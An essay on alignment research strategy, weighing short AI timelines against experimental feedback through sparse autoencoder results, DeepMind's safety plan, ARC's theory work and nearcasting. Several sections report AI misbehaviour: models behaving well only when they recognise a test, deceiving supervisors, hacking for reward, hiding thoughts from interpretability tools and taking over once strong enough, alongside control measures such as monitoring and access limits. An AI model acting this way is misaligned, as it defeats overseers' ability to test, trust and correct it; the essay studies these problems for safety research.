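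Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, worried that researchers would spend most of their effort on product engineering. He preferred to work directly on getting models to tell people everything they know, partly because researchers could then try many techniques quickly and get a tighter feedback loop. Cotra replied that if researchers aimed only at honesty, they might settle for correcting errors that humans can already notice easily. This made Hubinger more favourable to her plan, though he still suspected there was a better way to describe the goal. Both wanted feedback from real models but disagreed about which experiments would provide the most useful kind.

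### How the choice of score misled research on sparse autoencoders

Work on sparse autoencoders shows how much depends on that choice. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for splitting a language model's internal activity into parts people can understand. A model's internal state is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers suspect that the model stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and that only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each internal state by adding together a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept, such as legal language.

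If *x* is the original state, *y* the rebuilt one, and *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on the strengths of the dictionary entries, the standard training procedure makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *y*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Neither term measures whether the entries mean anything.

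Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that reconstructed the model's states more accurately for a given number of active entries, but later felt it had been slow to learn whether the tool did what the team wanted. Team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the dictionary an autoencoder learns. Researchers had used reconstruction accuracy as a substitute because they could measure it.

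A later experiment suggests that it was a poor substitute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions so that they could compare the dictionary with the right answer. They made some directions much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. Four leading designs each explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. This matters for safety because the concepts researchers most want to find, such as an intention to deceive, may be rare.

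Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping an important part of each autoencoder at, or close to, its random starting values. If the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder had learned the model's concepts, these handicapped versions should have done much worse. They did nearly as well, and on one measure slightly better:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
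|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or models can interpret the entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training one of these autoencoders took about 12 hours on a single processor, so the comparison required little compute by the field's standards. Researchers had run many experiments on sparse autoencoders, but the comparison had not become a standard check.

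Smith and colleagues learned more by using sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. They compared them with a simpler method, a linear probe, which adds up the model's internal numbers using weights fitted to labelled examples. They made the falsifiable prediction that a detector using only a few meaningful dictionary entries would be less easily misled by accidental patterns in its training examples, and so would cope better with unfamiliar requests. They tested this on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

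They measured performance by the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on the new ones. Detectors that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples properly. With about twenty entries, they did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the new ones, which was the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

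The team then trained a linear probe on the rebuilt states instead of the originals. Its performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones, more than twenty-five times as much. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for new requests, so a test on familiar data alone would have made it look almost harmless.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across 113 datasets. They tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to the options would help a practitioner who tries several kinds of detector and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The practitioner would have chosen the autoencoders for 14 of the datasets, but average performance on the final test fell slightly. The autoencoders also had no advantage when training data was scarce, unbalanced or full of wrong labels. A companion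 post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that promising results repeatedly "tricked" the researchers at first, and that the gains disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against.

Sparse autoencoders still proved useful in the practical tests for finding flaws in the data. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmless examples included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. They corrected this and similar flaws, which probably helped the linear probe too. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, think the tools are less effective when researchers already know which concept they want, but especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. That would explain why the harmful-request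 test went badly while the search for flaws in the data went well.

The DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after these results, though it kept them as one tool among several. The episode is good evidence that capable researchers can go wrong without noticing, and that an experiment can correct them. It also shows that running experiments isn't enough. For months, better reconstruction scores looked like progress, but the team learned much more from testing a prediction that could fail and making a fair comparison with a simple baseline.

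### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth collects several reasons why experiments may be a poor check on alignment. He accepts that trial and error works well in most technical fields. If it works for alignment too, he argues, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce the risk should mostly study cases where it fails.

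That conclusion is too quick, because trial and error helps only if somebody does it. If every safety researcher moved to the cases where it fails, there might be nobody left to use it on the problems it could solve. The two kinds of case also overlap, because researchers can sometimes find a smaller, testable version of a seemingly untestable problem, as Cotra did for supervising superhuman AI. Still, Wentworth's examples raise real difficulties.

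One problem is that people may reward what looks good. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others, so customers suffer while the dashboard improves. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect, because it rewards a model for behaviour that human judges like, including behaviour whose faults they overlook. Even a weak model can learn such behaviour, since people overlook some faults systematically.

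Sandwiching can reveal this problem. In the medical example, advice that merely sounds good would satisfy the non-experts but not the clinicians, and the gap between their verdicts would show how badly the model had fooled its supervisors. This works only while there are experts who know better. Wentworth compares later supervisors to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ritual that lets them see from afar. Even if the advisers debate, the lord knows too little chemistry to judge who is right.

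For that stage, Cotra hopes that a method that has worked for many tasks, and for people of many ability levels, will keep working when the model becomes slightly better than the best human. This is plausible for a small step, but less so as the gap between the model and its supervisors widens.

People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and publishes the plans without asking whether the generator could be turned into a bomb. Testing whether it produces electricity wouldn't reveal the danger. Theorists can't easily escape this difficulty, because they also have to think of the question. Experiments sometimes draw attention to things nobody asked about, as the question marks did at DeepMind.

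Leaded petrol is a harder example. It made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people took decades to become clear, so a laboratory trial of the fuel would not have revealed the harm. Researchers can't always shorten such a test. If an AI system's harms build up slowly across a whole society, the research cycle may be decades long even for someone who runs experiments every day.

### Failures that nobody can retry

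The most serious objection is that some failures may first appear in a system capable enough to stop people from trying again. A sudden jump in capability could produce such a system before anyone had tested a similar one. A system could also behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to succeed. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, warning that even if alignment is practically impossible, it might look easy until very powerful AI exists.

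Cotra replied that smaller betrayals will probably come before a large one. If a model deceives its supervisors over something trivial, researchers can study the deception and look for its causes. She was very uncertain how much this would help against a superintelligence, but thought other kinds of research had no clear advantage on the problem.

Christiano made a more precise reply in a 2022 exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He suggested looking for methods that have no particular reason to stop working just when failure becomes catastrophic. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, for instance, researchers can test that understanding on models that are still harmless. He also thought researchers could almost certainly study in advance how models cheat to obtain rewards. He gave a better than even chance that they could study deceptive models in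 advance too, if such models turned out to be a real problem.

Alfour doubted that methods which worked in the laboratory would keep working outside it. He said a model with internet access could keep notes online and might come to store its knowledge in ways that tools for reading its internals would miss. Christiano asked whether this would begin at about the same time as the catastrophe. If it began earlier, researchers could see their tools fail and look for better ones. Alfour expected the two to be connected because he thought this kind of change would cause the catastrophe.

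Much of the disagreement about experiments depends on the answer to Christiano's question. If the abilities that defeat a safety method appear well before the ability to take over, researchers will see the method fail in time to replace it. If both appear together, researchers may get no warning. Shah and colleagues plan repeated testing, which relies on progress without sudden jumps. Long timelines wouldn't guarantee such progress.

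### Models that recognise a test

A model doesn't need to be very powerful to make a test misleading. In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of bad behaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, partly suppressing the recognition, the model behaved badly in about 8 percent of cases.

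The zero was misleading, but a further experiment exposed the problem and partly corrected it. The 8 percent figure is also open to doubt. The direction might have carried some ideas about bad behaviour too, so subtracting it could have caused some of the behaviour the researchers then measured. The correction also relied on the model not hiding its thoughts from tools that read its internals. In the discussion of Cotra's draft, Hubinger said that once a model is actively trying to trick such tools, "we've already lost". He hoped researchers would use the tools earlier, to learn how to train models that never reach that point.

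Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model is safe if an unsafe model would rarely pass. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and a safe model would pass the test 95 percent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance of safety to 90 percent. But if an unsafe model recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 51 percent. Running the same test a hundred more times would add little, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

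A failed test is often easier to interpret than a passed one. When DeepMind's detectors did worse on unfamiliar requests, the team learned that its prediction was wrong, though not exactly why. The empirical-feedback argument relies mainly on results like this, which show that an idea is wrong. Wentworth's objections and the problem of models recognising tests do more to weaken the stronger claim that a model is safe because it has passed every test so far. But some of these problems also affect the search for mistakes, because researchers can't correct an error that their tests never reveal.

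### Whether a proof counts as feedback

The premise that theorists have most reason to dispute is that other approaches lack an equally good check. A mathematician who tries to prove a false statement may find a counterexample the same afternoon. If she finds a proof and a computer verifies it, she can be more confident that her conclusion follows from her assumptions than an experimenter can usually be about a result. A proof is a kind of feedback and can arrive faster than the results of training a large model.

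Christiano's pen-and-paper method is another check. His story of an AI that tampers with its cameras was enough to show that a training plan wasn't safe in every case, even if no existing model behaved that way. An experiment on a model too weak to tamper with its cameras would not have revealed the flaw.

A proof can't show whether its assumptions are true of a real model. Suppose a theorist proves that a training method always produces honest answers if the model stores each fact in one place. A real model may store the same fact in several places and use only some of them when it answers. The proof would still be valid, but a developer couldn't rely on it. Somebody would have to look inside the model to find the problem, because checking the proof again wouldn't reveal it.

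The Alignment Research Center faces a version of this gap because its algorithm succeeds on random networks, while developers use trained ones. Comparing the algorithm's estimates with the behavior of trained networks would test whether the theory applies to them.

Experiments don't always give clear answers either. When MIRI's experimental programme largely failed, Soares couldn't tell why, whereas Christiano may know fairly soon if ARC's theoretical approach is a bad bet. A researcher should therefore ask which mistake she is most likely to make. A proof is the better check for a faulty inference, but she needs an experiment to catch a false belief about how trained models behave.

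## Cases that tell the two arguments apart

When AGI is near and experiments are informative, both arguments favour studying present systems, so we can't tell from a researcher's choice to study them which argument persuaded her. To find out, we need cases where only one argument applies. The first argument depends on whether AGI will arrive soon, and the second on whether experiments on present systems would expose the most serious mistakes in a plan. What experiments can expose may vary from problem to problem. Researchers can already measure whether a detector of harmful requests works on unfamiliar wording, but they can't yet observe a model far more intelligent than its supervisors.

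The table shows what follows from each argument alone, assuming for now that later systems will resemble present ones.

| | Experiments expose most serious mistakes | Experiments expose few serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | Short timelines: study present systems, preferring methods that developers can use at once. Empirical feedback: study present systems, preferring experiments that could prove an idea wrong. | Short timelines: study present systems and get the best available methods into use. Empirical feedback: no reason to prefer present systems, so look for another check. |
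| AGI later | Short timelines: no reason to prefer present systems. Empirical feedback: study present systems and keep testing. | Neither argument gives a reason to prefer present systems. Slow theoretical work becomes a serious option. |

Even when both arguments favour working on present systems, they can favour different projects. Suppose a team has six months and could either install a monitor in a company's chatbot or train a small model to deceive people and check whether the monitor detects the deception. Someone worried about short timelines would lean towards installing the monitor, while someone worried about mistakes would want to test it first.

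### AGI soon, with little to learn from experiments

Suppose AGI is two years away, the main danger is a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, and weaker models give no warning of this. The empirical-feedback argument then provides no reason to work on present systems. The short-timelines argument still does, because developers could at least restrict their models' access and monitor their behavior, while a slower project would not be ready in time.

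Developers can have reason to rush a method into use even if nobody can test it, because some methods have support from outside alignment research. Shah and colleagues plan a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model. They would treat the model as a company's security staff treat an employee they don't trust, by limiting its access, logging its actions and looking for unusual behaviour. A model without a network connection can't copy itself over the network, whatever its motives are, so developers can rely on this restriction without an experiment that reveals those motives.

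This reasoning has limits, because a company that wants its model to do useful research can't cut it off from everything, and a sufficiently capable model might find a route that the security staff missed. The short-timelines argument is therefore weaker when feedback is poor, since it depends on the work having a reasonable chance of helping as well as being ready in time.

### AGI later, with good experiments

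Suppose AGI is 25 years away and experiments reliably expose mistakes. Short timelines are then no longer a reason to prefer working on present systems, but the empirical-feedback argument is as strong as before, provided that the findings still hold for later systems.

John Wentworth's *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) allows for favoring experiments even if AGI is not close. He estimates that at any given time a team could implement, test and deploy its best alignment idea in about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, he thinks researchers should mainly try to understand the problem better and look for better ideas. Although he has written at length about the failures of trial and error, he adds that this work need not be conceptual, because one can make a case that experiments and engineering feedback are the best way to improve understanding.

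Wentworth's 18 months is a rule of thumb about software projects. He thinks a competent team that takes longer has usually run into an unsolved research problem. When a commenter asked what would change if deployment took five years, he replied that he would care about the chance of AGI within roughly five years, but would still mostly not care whether it was 30 years away or 100. The relevant deadline therefore depends on how long it takes to put an idea into use.

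### Theory aimed at machine learning

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on machine learning but relies little on experiments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ARC's reputation for research that is unusually theoretical and abstract compared with other safety work. If short timelines and experimental feedback were the only reasons to work on prosaic alignment, ARC's work before the recent forecasts of short timelines would be hard to explain.

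Christiano gives other reasons in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for preventing a model from deceiving its makers depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they behave in new situations. He wanted a technique that would work however those facts turned out. Such a technique would have a good chance of working even if researchers didn't know what future AI would look like or how quickly it would advance, so the case for seeking it doesn't depend on a particular timeline. He also expected to make faster progress working on paper than running experiments.

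In one example of this kind of checking, he considered a training method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data. In his first story of how it might fail, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the data off the simulation. Facts about people or objects would then make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out, and people would learn nothing about the things they care about.

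When Christiano examined the story more closely, he found that it was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself in full detail. He then changed the story so that the AI used concepts coarser than atoms but still alien to people, and the problem returned. By working through the story, he corrected an error in his objection and then formed a better objection, without an experiment.

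He didn't think theory would be enough. In 2021 he saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he expected that making it work in practice would take orders of magnitude more effort than the theory. He wanted both kinds of work done in parallel.

By 2026 he also believed that time was short. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He doubts that researchers will learn how to fix these methods from their failures, because small and large failures may be so alike. A model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to earn a reward is doing, on a small scale, what a smarter model would do if it tried to take over the US government. Nothing conceptually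 surprising has to happen in between, so researchers may learn little from the later failure that they hadn't learned from the earlier one.

This puts Christiano close to the case where the deadline is near and experiments don't help, at least for the problem he has chosen. Someone thinking only about the deadline would probably tell him to improve existing methods. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he gives a similar argument as one of the main ones against working on ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but AI takes over anyway because people apply them badly.

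Christiano still thinks the gamble is worthwhile. Counting the smaller ways it might help, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. So a near deadline can support working on a long shot if success would matter enough and few others are trying. These are his own rough estimates about the organisation he leads, and someone who gave ARC a 1 percent chance of success could accept the same deadline and work on something else.

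### Toy models

Experiments don't have to involve the most capable models. Researchers deliberately keep toy models small enough to study thoroughly, and they can often learn from them within hours that an idea is wrong.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses toy models to check its theory. It has organised a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform, to improve its algorithms for estimating the output of random neural networks. Anyone can check such an estimate by running the network on many inputs. ARC has also assembled a collection of very small trained networks called AlgZoo. One has only 432 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained to find the second-largest number in a list. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

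ARC sets a demanding standard for explanations. An explanation of a chess program, for example, should let researchers predict how often the program will beat another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the program sometimes loses on purpose, the explanation should predict a lower chance of winning in those games. Christiano thinks explaining a chess-playing network would be about as hard as explaining a language model, so even success on AlgZoo would leave ARC far from explaining either.

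The empirical-feedback argument strongly supports this kind of work, because ARC has defined success precisely enough to know that it hasn't succeeded yet, and it is prepared to abandon any method whose compute needs grow faster than those of training as networks get larger. The short-timelines argument gives much less support, because developers can't use a partial explanation of a 432-parameter network to make a chatbot safer next month. Someone who cared only about short timelines would need a reason to expect rapid progress from networks of that size to large models.

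A result about a toy model with 432 parameters may not hold for a network with a trillion, and a researcher who picks toy models for convenience could get quick answers to the wrong question. ARC's rule of checking how a method scales before relying on it addresses part of this problem, but it doesn't show whether a large trained network contains kinds of structure that no small one has.

### Nearcasting, which gets feedback without experiments

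Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls another way of planning around present systems "nearcasting". It means asking what people should do about transformative AI (AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology) if it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Nearcasting doesn't require believing that it will, and Karnofsky adopted it while saying that such AI might be an indeterminate number of decades away.

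In his main scenario, a fictional company believes it can build transformative AI within about a year. It trains its models by rewarding behaviour that people approve of across many tasks. It can delay a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor overtaking it. These details let him ask concrete questions about what the company should do with the methods available.

Karnofsky gives two reasons that correspond loosely to the two arguments. One is that if transformative AI comes soon, the assumption of a familiar world is most likely to be true and people would have the least time to react, so thinking in advance would be especially valuable. This resembles the leverage premise of the short-timelines argument.

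The other reason is feedback. If people repeat the exercise every few years, they can see how their conclusions change as the world changes. Karnofsky thinks they might learn more from this than from refining one plan for AI that is 30 years away. But this feedback comes from comparing successive imagined scenarios, without any experiment. He doesn't consider it a good feedback loop, and recommends it partly because strategists have so few others.

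Suppose a nearcaster recommends strict security in 2027 and international inspections in 2029. The change shows that her advice depends on something that happened in those two years, but it doesn't show whether either recommendation would have worked. If researchers predict that a detector will work on unfamiliar requests and it fails, they have a result that contradicts their prediction. A nearcaster gets no comparable result until transformative AI arrives, and by then it may be too late to correct the advice.

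Nearcasting also offers a reason to think about present systems even when AGI is distant and experiments are unavailable. People can imagine a familiar scenario in more detail, then ask which conclusions would change if the world were different. This modest reason supports using present systems as a starting point for planning more than it supports any particular kind of alignment research.

### The two arguments in Google DeepMind's plan

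Google DeepMind's safety plan from April 2025 contains both arguments. Shah and colleagues begin with a trade-off between approaches that could provide stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time and approaches that are "more ad hoc, empirical, and ready sooner". Being empirical and being ready sooner often go together, but they don't have to, since an experiment can take ten years and a simple argument on paper can be ready within a day.

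The plan then separates them. It rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep using the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI could speed up AI research, which would speed up AI progress further.
- Capability will grow without large jumps as long as developers increase computing power, data and research effort fairly gradually.

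Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put into practice quickly whenever needed, because powerful AI could arrive by 2030. They define powerful AI as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave slower foundational research out of the plan, though they think it is worth funding. Their examples are the science of deep learning, formal methods (mathematical techniques for verifying software) and agent foundations (the kind of theory that MIRI once pursued).

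The case for repeated testing instead assumes that capabilities grow gradually. If they do, developers can discover when one of their ideas stops being true. They can also focus on the next few steps in capability and leave more distant problems until they know more.

Changing one assumption at a time shows that either argument can fail without the other. If DeepMind learned that powerful AI could not arrive before 2045, it would lose its main reason for leaving slow foundational research out of the plan, but it would still have reason to test each new model. Suppose instead that powerful AI could still arrive by 2030, but in a single jump from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. Shah and colleagues think they would then very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Testing today's models would give them little protection, but they would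 need usable safety measures just as urgently.

### Why DeepMind measures continuity against inputs

Shah and colleagues assume that AI capability improves steadily relative to developers' inputs (computing power, data and research effort), not from year to year. They couldn't assume steady improvement over time because they also think AI may start speeding up AI research, which could make capability rise very quickly.

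Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10.

Suppose a model's score on a broad test rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in effective computing power, which now grows tenfold a year. The score then rises by 5 points a year. If automated researchers sped this growth up to tenfold a month, the score would rise by 60 points a year. The line would turn steeply upwards on a graph of score against time, but it would stay straight on a graph of score against effective computing power on a logarithmic scale.

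A developer who tests a model after every tenfold increase sees the same 5-point step in both periods. The size of that step matters more than the date for finding flawed assumptions, because a safety method that works on one model is more likely to work on the next if the two are similar. Developers can also choose how far to scale a model before testing it again.

Calendar time still matters after a test reveals a failure. Suppose researchers need three months to understand and repair it. If inputs grow tenfold a year, the researchers finish well before the next tenfold increase. If inputs grow tenfold a month, developers will have made three more such increases by then, unless they wait. Continuity against inputs ensures that warnings can appear, but somebody still has to act on them in time. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect AI to take on more of the safety work if progress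 accelerates.

### How good the evidence for gradual growth is

Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. A sudden improvement at one narrow task is less worrying because a model usually needs several other abilities to carry out a dangerous plan.

Their evidence is fairly good for broad measures of capability. They cite a search through the history of technology which found that very large jumps are rare in things people are working hard to improve. They also cite a study that used results from existing models to predict the average scores, on large collections of tests, of models trained with ten times as much computing power. The predictions were wrong by up to 20 percentage points. This is evidence against wild unpredictability, but an error of 20 points could still hide a change that matters for safety.

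Individual tasks are less predictable. Sometimes a model seems to make no progress until it reaches a certain size and then improves sharply. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy went from chance to above 90 percent in one step, and the two they describe involved about a tenfold or greater increase in training computation. Other researchers have shown that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a test gives partial credit, the improvement often looks smooth.

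Yet people often care about the all-or-nothing result, as Shah and colleagues point out. Suppose a cyberattack requires twenty steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will succeed in about 1 percent of attempts (0.8^20). At 95 percent per step, it succeeds in 36 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent, in 82 percent. Someone counting only successful attacks would see the model go from almost harmless to dangerous, even though its accuracy on individual steps improved steadily. Developers can get a warning only if they measure the steps before anyone completes the whole attack.

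### The continuity premise

Both arguments depend on the continuity premise, which combines two easily confused claims. One is that capability will grow gradually, and the other is that developers will keep using the same methods.

Either claim could be true without the other. Imagine a new kind of network that starts out weaker than the transformer, improves for two years and slowly overtakes it. The best available capability would rise smoothly throughout, but a tool for reading a transformer's internals might be useless on the new network. Now imagine developers keep the transformer, and a slight increase in size makes it reliable enough to complete long attacks. The tool might still work, but developers would have had little warning that they needed it.

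The short-timelines argument depends mainly on training methods staying similar, because a safety measure developed for today's training process will help in two years only if developers still use a process like it. The empirical-feedback argument also depends on this, since otherwise experiments would reveal mistakes about a kind of system that developers no longer build. In addition, it requires capabilities to grow gradually enough that failures appear first in harmless models.

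Shah and colleagues make a separate assumption that the method will persist. If the current paradigm stalls before AI becomes dangerous, both the danger and much of their research will become less relevant. If a new paradigm replaces it, they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. They also think it possible, but unlikely, that a very different training technique could appear within the current paradigm and produce a jump.

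The evidence that current methods will persist is strong for the next few years and weaker after that. Genewein and colleagues say that the likely architecture of human-level AGI is more concrete than ever, though not certain. They think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but might equally reach the limits of the current paradigm by then. They also list paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, so the methods could still change after the first AGI.

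Christiano is more confident, and suspects that the changes between the AI of 2026 and broadly superhuman AI will be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. But he still estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance of breakdown, since familiar AI doesn't guarantee that familiar safety methods will keep working. A method that relies on people recognising bad behaviour could fail simply because the same kind of model has become better at hiding it.

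Some findings should remain useful even if AGI is built by a different method. When AI Impacts asked Christiano in 2019 what he would do if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, he said his solution might become totally useless, but many of the smaller problems would probably be the same. He thought aligning expert systems, which follow rules written by people, would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He also expected learning to play some part in powerful AI, even if other techniques did too. Cotra's proposal for practising supervision could well remain useful, since people could apply it to any system that knows more than they do, whereas the location of one concept inside one transformer probably wouldn't.

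### Whether dates matter in themselves

In August 2022, Wentworth, Daniel Paleka and Adam Jermyn discussed how dates and methods are related, in the comments on Wentworth's post about timelines.

Paleka objected that whether AGI arrives within ten years or in ten to thirty is closely correlated with whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones. He thought this affects the choice of research more than Wentworth had allowed. His example was research on the internals of transformers, which might fail completely on another architecture even if the model wasn't deceptive. Of the results in Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers, he thought only the work on superposition had a chance of carrying over. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

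Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters a great deal, but regarded it as a separate question. He thought most people who forecast dates would do more useful work by asking directly which architecture will take off first, or what properties it will have. A date might be a clue to the answer, but researchers could look for better ones.

Jermyn replied that the date is a useful clue to the architecture, because AGI that comes soon will probably use something like transformers, whereas a longer wait gives people time to invent an alternative. Wentworth accepted the correlation but thought whichever architecture takes off first determines when AGI arrives, not the reverse. He did allow that the time the current architecture would need to reach AGI, if nothing replaced it, could help determine whether something does.

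Jermyn then offered a case in which the delay comes first. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, he would expect AGI much later, for a reason unrelated to which architecture is best. Researchers would then have many more years to discover designs that need less computation, so he would also be less confident that AGI would come from deep learning.

The example refutes the claim that dates are only a consequence of the architecture. It doesn't show that a date alone predicts the method, because different causes of delay have different effects. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 90 percent chance of using present methods if it arrives within five years, and 50 percent if it arrives later. If she thinks early arrival is 60 percent likely, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74 percent. If news lowers her estimate of early arrival to 20 percent, the overall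 chance falls to 58 percent.

But whether that calculation applies depends on what the news was. If larger models have stopped improving, present methods may be near their limit, and 58 percent could be too high. If governments have frozen all AI research for ten years, developers may resume with the methods they had before, and 58 percent could be too low. Both events delay AGI, but they have opposite implications for whether her findings will still apply. Christiano noticed a similar difficulty in 2019. He said his timelines would change a lot if he learned that AGI would not be prosaic, but he had no strong view about whether they would become shorter or longer.

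Another commenter objected that some research, such as trying to define an agent, is worth starting only if there is plenty of time. Wentworth disagreed, because he expects most of the important progress to come from solving problems that block many approaches at once. His own work on abstraction began with questions about the foundations of agency, but he thinks one of its hypotheses could also help people who build tools for reading models' internals. If he is right, a researcher who expects the architecture to change can still do useful work on today's models, provided she chooses a problem that the next architecture is likely to share.

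## What longer timelines imply for each argument

Suppose a researcher expected AGI at the end of 2028, two years from now, but new evidence moved her estimate to 2046. She has been studying present systems because she thought timelines were short and because she can get experimental feedback from them, and she wants to know which of these reasons still apply.

Longer timelines weaken the short-timelines argument most. She no longer expects AGI soon, so the argument's premises about present methods and leverage apply to a case she thinks unlikely. Its last premise, that rival kinds of work could not be ready in time, no longer holds either.

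Some safety plans explicitly assume that there may not be time to solve alignment definitively. Sam Bowman, writing on Anthropic's research blog in 2025, thought that a definitive solution could easily take many years, and that developers could not count on having that long before using early AGI systems. He therefore proposed to muddle through without a deep understanding of the problem. If AGI were twenty years away, alignment would be just as hard, but he would lose this reason for settling for less than a definitive solution.

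Longer timelines weaken the empirical-feedback argument less than the short-timelines argument, and they leave time for many more research cycles. However, findings from today's models then have to hold for systems built twenty years later. Longer timelines also help theoretical research, since a theorist who would have learned nothing in two years may discover several times in twenty years that she was wrong.

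### A worked comparison

A small calculation shows how these changes combine. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

A team holds a mistaken idea about alignment, and each research cycle has a 30 percent chance of exposing the mistake. If the team runs experiments, a cycle takes half a year. If it does theoretical work, a cycle takes five years. After *n* complete cycles, the chance that the team has found its mistake is 1 − 0.7^*n*. That only helps if what the team learned is still true of AGI, so the score multiplies this chance by transfer, the degree to which a result about one system holds for a later one:

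score = transfer × (1 − 0.7^*n*)

With two years left, experimenters complete four cycles and have a 0.76 chance of finding the mistake. If transfer over two years is 0.9, they score 0.68. Theorists do not finish their first cycle, so they score 0.

With twenty years left, theorists complete four cycles, which gives them a 0.76 chance of finding the mistake. If their transfer is 0.8, they score 0.76 × 0.8, or 0.61. Experimenters complete forty cycles and are almost certain to find the mistake, so their score equals their transfer. They beat the theorists if their transfer is still 0.9 but lose if it has fallen to 0.4. AGI arrives in 2046 in both cases, so the date alone can't determine which group scores higher.

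The date does affect how much transfer experiments need in order to match theory:

| Years until AGI | Chance that experiments expose the mistake | Theory's score | Transfer that experiments need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 40 | over 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column rises more and more slowly and never passes 0.8, the transfer value for theory. Someone confident that transfer for experiments will stay at 0.9 should therefore prefer experiments at every date. Someone who expects it to be 0.5 should prefer experiments if ten years are left and theory if twenty are. Making theory more productive doesn't raise this limit. Even if each of its cycles had a 60 percent chance of exposing the mistake, theory would score only 0.78 after twenty years.

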